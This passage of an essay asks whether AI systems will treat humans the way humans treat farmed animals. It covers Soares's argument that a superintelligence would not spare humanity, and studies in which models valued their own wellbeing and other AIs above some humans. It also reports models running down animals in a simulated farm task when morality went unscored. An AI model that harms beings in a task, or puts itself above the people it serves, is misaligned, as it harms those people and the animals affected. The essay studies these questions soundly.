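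An advocate of reciprocity can accept all this, because she is relying on stronger agents, not humans, to reward the AI for sparing humans. Soares doubts that they would either. He sees no reason to think the stars are full of minds that punish anyone who exploits a rock. Even if some did, they would have to offer a great deal to make up for the loss of half the universe. In terms of the earlier condition, he thinks r is very small and c is enormous.

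Soares applies the same objection about reference classes to simulations. An AI might wonder whether it was living in a simulation, and whether the people running it would reward it for being nice to humans. He asks why they wouldn't reward it for filling the universe with corkscrews instead. Anyone who expects the AI to please simulators who like humans has to explain why it would choose them over simulators who want something else.

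Several commenters thought the humans in Soares's argument were asking for too much. One said the argument didn't refute a weaker claim, which Soares had debated with Christiano, that AIs might spend a tiny fraction of their resources on what existing humans want. Soares agreed that a star system, roughly 10⁻²⁴ of what an AI could reach, would be easier to get than half the universe. But he thought a superintelligence could still become confident that the humans' decision hadn't depended on its own, and confident enough to refuse them even a star system.

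That answer deals with a bargain between the AI and humans, but a stronger third party could still make a small gift worthwhile. If B is everything the AI has and c is one star system, then q × r only has to exceed 10⁻²⁴. But equally small chances support countless other gifts. Soares argues that any simulators would spread their concern over too many goals for humans to outbid the rest.

Other replies suggested that distant friends, meaning humans in other parts of the universe or in other branches of quantum reality, might build friendly AIs and offer the paperclip-maker something in exchange for sparing its creators. One commenter suggested a mutual insurance pact between evolved minds. Soares accepted that distant friends might do something for humans, but he regarded this as charity rather than a bargain struck by the humans being helped. He also pointed out that an AI might kill everyone,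 keep recordings of their brains, and sell those to passing aliens. A pact between evolved minds that build AIs would again restrict the reference class to one that includes humans and leaves out pigs.

Another commenter hoped that an AI might reason as if it didn't yet know which agent it would turn out to be. It would then have a reason to protect humans, because it might have turned out to share their values, just as someone has a reason to agree to pay God before the coin lands. A critic answered that an AI that already knows it wants paperclips has no incentive to start reasoning this way. Its builders could try to make it reason this way from the start, but if they could control its thinking that well, they could probably train it to care about weaker beings directly.

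## Check which classes AI models favour, and choose one to train for

Researchers can use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to test whether AIs adopt human boundaries of moral concern (the inheritance claim) and which boundaries builders could train them to respect (the design claim). Advocates of either claim can therefore support it with experiments as well as analogies.

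### Why training examples leave the class open

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. They then train it on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly. They never have to tell it which class of beings to care about. The model learns from cases, so any boundary it draws around such a class must come from those cases and from its tendency to learn some patterns before others.

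Suppose trainers reward a model for advising people to be kind to pigs and dogs. The rewards fit the rule "be kind to mammals", but they also fit "be kind to beings that feel pain" and "say whatever the trainers praise". More examples about pigs and dogs won't distinguish between these rules. If the examples leave out twenty other kinds of being, from octopuses to robots, a rule can include or exclude each one, so 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different classes agree with every example. Most are as contrived as "grue" and a model is unlikely to learn them, but several simple ones remain.

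Trainers can tell the simple rules apart by testing the model on beings they held out of training.

| Test case | "Mammals" | "Beings that feel pain" | "Whatever the trainers praise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bat | Kind | Kind | Kind |
| An octopus | Indifferent | Kind | Kind |
| A pig's body kept alive without a brain | Kind | Indifferent | Unclear |
| An octopus, when the trainers reward only speed | Indifferent | Kind | Indifferent |

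Trainers can't use the bat to tell the three rules apart, because all three predict kindness. For the octopus, the first rule makes a different prediction from the other two. The last row matters most for safety, because a model that is kind only when kindness is rewarded may stop being kind once nobody is scoring it.

A language model's training data covers octopuses, so trainers can't completely hold them out as a test case. They can instead invent a species and change one feature at a time, such as whether it has fur, avoids injury or can do algebra. They should also include non-sentient things that resemble sentient beings, such as a toy that squeals, to catch a model that extends moral concern to everything. Even a well-designed test is limited, because nobody can yet test an AI that has as much power over humans as humans have over pigs.

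### What models say about animals

In 2022 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues, including Peter Singer, warned that AI systems were reproducing biases against farmed animals, but the models they examined are long out of date. Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues published a larger test, AnimalHarmBench, in 2025. They combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations to make 2,500 questions, and added 1,850 titles of Reddit posts. Other models judged whether each answer made harm to animals more or less likely. Scores differed between kinds of animal, which suggests that the models weren't simply applying the class "animals".

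In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models 1,003 statements that treated animals as things to use, such as a speaker's praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified 49% of the statements about fur as wrong, compared with 28% of those about meat.

The researchers also asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models went along with sentences about pigs, cows or chickens 59% of the time, but refused those about cats, dogs or dolphins 95% of the time.

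This supports the inheritance claim. Pigs and dogs are both mammals and both feel pain, so neither class explains the difference, but Western eating habits do. The experiment doesn't show how the models came to make this distinction. They may have learned it from text, or developers may have trained them to refuse requests that suggest cruelty to pets.

In another experiment, seven models had to decide who should get a medicine that could save only one patient. The patients were humans or chimpanzees, and the researchers varied their cognitive ability while keeping their capacity to suffer the same. The middle columns of the table show what the choices would be under three simple rules.

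| Patients | Favour humans | Count equal suffering equally | Favour the more able | What the models chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee of equal ability | Human | Either | Either | All seven had no preference |
| Chimpanzee more able than the human | Human | Either | Chimpanzee | Five chose the chimpanzee, two had no preference |
| Human more able than the chimpanzee | Human | Either | Human | Six chose the human |
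| Two humans of different ability | Either | Either | The more able | Nearly all chose the more able |

Human participants in an earlier study favoured the human in every comparison with a chimpanzee. Most of the models instead behaved as if they were choosing based on ability, which is close to the critic's suggestion that an AI might care about beings in proportion to their intelligence. A future AI that used the same rule to choose between a human and another AI might well choose the AI.

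Only one model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave answers consistent with equal concern for suffering, but a model that chose the middle of the scale whenever it was unsure would give similar answers. The questions also drew attention to ability, and Jotautaitė and colleagues don't know whether the models would have given as much weight to an irrelevant feature if the questions had stressed that instead.

When the seven models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. This counts against the argument that AIs will learn from pig farms to mistreat humans, because the models put humans first despite having learned from text in which most people take pig farming for granted. They seem to have copied whom humans favour rather than a general rule about how the strong treat the weak. However, they were answering a questionnaire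 and had no power over anyone.

### What models do when kindness has a price

People who say they care about animals don't always act on it, and the same could be true of models. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models drive tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped and the model chose between driving over the animal, which used no fuel, and going round it, which usually used two units. Each tractor had enough fuel to bring in the harvest without hitting anything. Hitting a rock used ten units, and every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so the models understood the controls.

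One version of the instructions said the team would earn points for crops, teamwork and morality, without defining morality. The other mentioned only crops and teamwork. Six models that reasoned before answering gave usable results under both versions. Five of the six drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met when the instructions mentioned morality, but all six drove over at least 84% when the instructions left it out. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 0.4% to 100%.

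This resembles the case of the octopus and the trainers who reward only speed, and the result fits "whatever the trainers praise" uncomfortably well. Without the moral instruction, DeepSeek V3.1 considered that it might be supposed to avoid animals, noted that the instructions mentioned no penalty, and drove over the pig. Brazilek and colleagues point out that the moral instruction might also work by reminding models that consequences matter. Even so, its effect was fragile, as four lines about how to operate the tractor raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4% to 39%.

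All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. If the models had no such preference, all nine would differ in the same direction only about four times in a thousand. The models also hit boars more often than pigs, which are close relatives and presumably feel pain in much the same way. The researchers suspect that the models treated farm animals partly as property. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour fits this, since it also spared 99% of the hay bales, and its stated reason was to avoid damaging them.

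A class such as "animals that people value" would fit both this result and the seemingly contradictory finding that models protect dogs and dolphins but accept the killing of pigs. The value would come from money in the first case and from affection in the second. Few people are fond of the wild animals on the farm, such as opossums and boars. If models have learned this class, an AI would protect humans only if it counted humans among those who do the valuing.

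Another test gave models no hint that their choices could harm animals. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book outings for customers in thirteen destinations. On average, 65% of the options harmed no animals, so a model choosing at random would score 65%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 64.7%, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19%. These scores exaggerate the models' indifference, because the researchers deliberately made a harmful option the closest match to each customer's request. Scores rose by 17 to 77 points when the system prompt described a travel company that favoured outings good for people, animals and places.

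We can learn more about the class from the differences between outings. The models avoided harm in 83% of bookings when the harmful option was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but in only 1% when it was a marine park in Orlando. They avoided harm in 45% of bookings when the option was elephant rides in Thailand, compared with 2% for camel rides in Morocco. A boundary between kinds of being can hardly explain the gap between Hawaii and Orlando, since both outings involve captive sea animals.

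Scores tended to be higher for activities whose effects on animals had received more publicity, with a correlation of 0.58. The models may have learned a list of practices that people condemn. Thirteen outings are too few to establish this, but another test also suggests it. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* found that almost all models struggled when compassion for animals conflicted with cultural or religious sensitivities. An AI that had learned only such a list would have little guidance about a practice that nobody had yet condemned, such as a new way of using humans.

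### Whose lives models count for more

A being can fall inside an AI's class and still count for very little. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured this by making models choose between many pairs of outcomes. They gave each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model tended to choose the outcome with the higher number. For N lives or other units of some good X, they fitted the curve

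U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where a and b depend on the good. Suppose a is 1 for lives in two countries, while b is 2.3 for the first country and 0 for the second. Saving one life in the first country has a utility of 2.3, and since ln(10) is about 2.3, the model would be indifferent between that and saving ten lives in the second.

The researchers found from GPT-4o's actual answers that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. An advocate might take this as early evidence that AIs will favour their own kind.

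Two later studies suggest that the exchange rates are less fixed than they looked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar choices to five models, sometimes as bare questions and sometimes within a task such as writing a news article or a school essay. The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, but the exchange rates typically changed with the task by a factor of about 2.5, so a rate of ten to one could become four to one or twenty-five to one.

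Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate models. They told seven models that a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving animals of a certain species, if the model's essay or translation won a competition. Models that wanted these outcomes might be expected to write better for prizes they had ranked highly. Judges who didn't know the prize preferred the work done for the high-ranked prize 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time.

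The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and caring about an outcome doesn't always lead to a better essay. But the result should make an advocate cautious about saying that AIs already value themselves above people, because a pattern in a model's choices between sentences may not reflect a goal it pursues elsewhere.

Models may also favour AIs in ordinary decisions. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had models choose between descriptions of the same products or scientific papers, some written by humans and some by other models. The models mostly preferred the model-written versions, and the researchers warned that AIs making economic decisions could discriminate against humans in general.

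A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference for text from the same model. Models therefore don't seem to favour themselves, and they may not be favouring AIs as such either. They may just like a style that models tend to share, much as an examiner who likes tidy handwriting may favour pupils from a school that teaches it. To tell whether models favour the style or the author, researchers could have humans write in the models' style and models write in a human one. Even a preference for AI authors would fall short of moral concern for AIs, though it could still lead an AI to reject a person's job application.

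### Whether concern for animals spreads to humans

CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning) is a research group that wants to train AIs to care about suffering. In *AGI alignment to nonhumans*, it worries that AIs may generalise from disregard for animals to disregard for any powerless being, eventually including humans. The models that saved one human over a hundred pigs are evidence against this, at least for current systems. But training a model to care about animals might still make it care more about humans.

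In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), CaML tested whether training a model on animal welfare also increases its compassion for humans. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, on about 2,700 synthetic documents about animal welfare that never mentioned compassion for humans. They trained a second copy on documents about urban density, to make sure that any change came from the subject and not just from extra training. They asked both copies questions about people, such as how to stop a homeless person from asking for money outside an office. Answers from the copy trained on animal welfare showed significantly more compassion for humans (p = 0.007), and the difference remained after some unrelated training (p = 0.009).

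This is the right kind of test because humans were the held-out class, and the result suggests that the model had learned something broader than "care about animals". But "care about beings that can suffer" is only one possibility. The documents repeated phrases about welfare and presented compassion as something respectable institutions practise, so the model may have learned to sound like a conscientious official, who would be considerate about both homeless people and foxes. Also, only five of the questions dealt directly with compassion for humans, the test used one small model, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

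The copy trained on animals also did slightly worse on questions testing whether it limited its concern to beings that might plausibly be sentient. If that result holds up, the training extended the model's concern a little too far. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect more training would fix the problem. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's concern extended to AIs. This matters because a model concerned for AIs might have to weigh their interests against those of humans.

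Lasting effects were harder to achieve. On a test of reasoning about animals, a model trained on documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers about animals. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. In a separate comparison, the model trained on animal documents still led one trained on urban density by 11 points after a similar amount of unrelated training. Some of the compassion survived, but commercial developers use far more than 5,000 examples.

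### The programming dilemma

These experiments matter most for the design claim. In the original exchange, the defender hoped that designers would build AIs to care about suffering. The critic posed a dilemma by answering that such designers could program AIs to care about humans instead.

1. Either builders can choose which beings an AI cares about, or they can't.
2. If they can, they can protect humans by choosing humans, so human safety gives them no reason to include pigs.
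3. If they can't, there is no point in telling them to choose beings that suffer.
4. Either way, human safety gives builders no reason to train AIs to care about animals.

The first step is weak because control can be partial. Builders can influence what a model learns without determining it exactly. Telling a model to be moral greatly changed its treatment of animals, yet a few lines about tractors undid much of the effect in some models. Builders should therefore ask which class they are most likely to succeed in teaching. A broad class might be easier to teach than a narrow one, or its effect might last longer.

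One reason to expect this is that "it can suffer" is a single property, whereas a rule about humans has to cover embryos, people with artificial brains and any other doubtful cases. Another is that a model that cared about suffering but made an exception for pigs might resolve the inconsistency in the wrong direction. The LessWrong post *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs* predicts that training on broader values such as general compassion will work better, and reports some evidence for this. Another version of the post calls the idea more speculative.

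On the other side, humans write mostly about humans, so a model has far more examples of people mattering than of shrimps mattering. The experiments give this only limited support. Models nearly always chose to save a human over dogs or pigs, but they didn't favour a human over an equally able chimpanzee. Their concern for animals also varied with the publicity, the instructions and the species. In addition, "it can suffer" is a simple rule only if you can tell what suffers.

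A calculation with invented numbers shows what the defender needs. Suppose training for "humans" succeeds 60% of the time and protects people whenever it succeeds. Training for "beings that can suffer" succeeds 70% of the time, but in a tenth of those successes the AI sacrifices humans for the sake of more numerous beings. The broader target then protects humans 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of the time. That is slightly better than 60%, but if the AI sacrificed humans in a fifth of the successes, the figure would fall to 56%. For the defender's reply to work, the broader class has to be easier to teach by enough to make up for the risk that humans lose out inside it. (The sums ignore what happens when training fails.)

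Researchers could test the first half of this by training one copy of a model on compassion for humans and another on compassion for all sentient beings, using the same number of documents. They would then give both copies the same unrelated training and see which lost its concern for humans first. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say that a comparison with documents about human welfare would be valuable, but their experiment didn't include one. Until someone runs this test, the defender's reply is only a reasonable hypothesis.

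### Sentient life, humans only, or humans first

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, defended the broad target in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about sentient life than one that cares about human life alone, because the AI will itself be sentient. He compared this to human empathy for animals, which he thinks arises because people model others with the same parts of the brain they use to model themselves.

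Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. If there were a trillion sentient AIs and eight billion humans, humans would make up less than 1% of the beings the AI cared about. Sutskever accepted that sentience might not be the best criterion, though he thought companies should consider it. He added that capping the power of the most powerful AIs would help.

Patel's objection seems right if the aim is to protect humans, and it is the same as the insect problem, with machines in place of ants. Another problem with Sutskever's explanation is that an AI that empathises with others by modelling them on itself should find it easier to empathise with other AIs than with humans, and with humans than with shrimps. This process might also never start, since nobody knows whether a future AI will be sentient.

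Roger Dearnaley, who wrote the essay *Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, prefers AIs that give moral weight only to humans. Animals would still have some protection, because many people care about them and an AI that served humans would take this into account. Dearnaley also argues that a properly aligned AI would want only what is good for humans, so it would not ask for moral weight of its own, and trillions of AIs would not outvote people. The drawback is that the treatment of pigs would still depend on how much humans cared about them. If people's power grew faster than their concern for animals, the AI might help them build larger and more efficient farms.

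In a 2023 paper, the philosopher Adrià Moret argues for extending coherent extrapolated volition to all sentient beings. Under this proposal, which Yudkowsky made in 2004, an AI would do what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Moret thinks the reasons for counting every human's wishes, not just the programmers', extend to animals. But it is hard to say what a hen would want if she knew more and thought faster, or whether she would still be a hen. If every sentient being's wishes count equally, Patel's objection applies here too.

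Moret took a more modest position in *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals*, a 2025 paper with Yip Fai Tse, Soenke Ziesche and Peter Singer. They argue that developers should give AIs at least a basic concern for animals, so that AIs avoid harming them when they can do so without significant drawbacks. A tractor that uses two units of spare fuel to avoid a pig would meet this standard.

| Target | What happens to pigs | What happens to humans | What makes training difficult |
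|---|---|---|---|
| All sentient life | The AI protects them directly | The AI protects them, but other beings may outnumber them | Nobody can label the doubtful cases |
| Humans only | Their treatment depends on human wishes | The AI puts them first | Humans disagree about what they want |
| Humans first, with basic concern for animals | The AI avoids harming them when this is cheap | The AI puts them first | Trainers have to say what counts as cheap |

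For builders who want to protect both humans and pigs, the last target looks best on present evidence. It explicitly puts humans first, so it doesn't rely on concern for pigs spreading to people. Trainers can also begin with vertebrates, about which there is little doubt, and leave shrimps and language models until they know more. But the target falls short of what many animal advocates want, because ending only the cruelty that is easy to end would leave much of the rest in place. It also puts humans first only because the AI's builders chose to, which Singer would call a bias.

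### What developers have written

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, setting out the character and values it hopes training will give them. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh, among many other things, the welfare of any non-human beings whose interests matter morally, and treats Claude's own moral status as an open question. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, starts from the company's mission to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That wording is closer to the humans-only target, though it doesn't forbid concern for animals.

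Brazilek and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI identifies non-human welfare as a systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, which gives them a reason to run tests like the travel-booking one.

Anthropic's wording is the most inclusive of these, but it doesn't specify a class. "Non-human beings whose interests matter morally" could include pigs and exclude bees, or include both and Claude as well. The model has to settle such cases from its training examples, which again fit more than one rule. Good wording also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In the tractor game, Claude Sonnet 5 ran down 18% of the animals it met even when told that morality would count.
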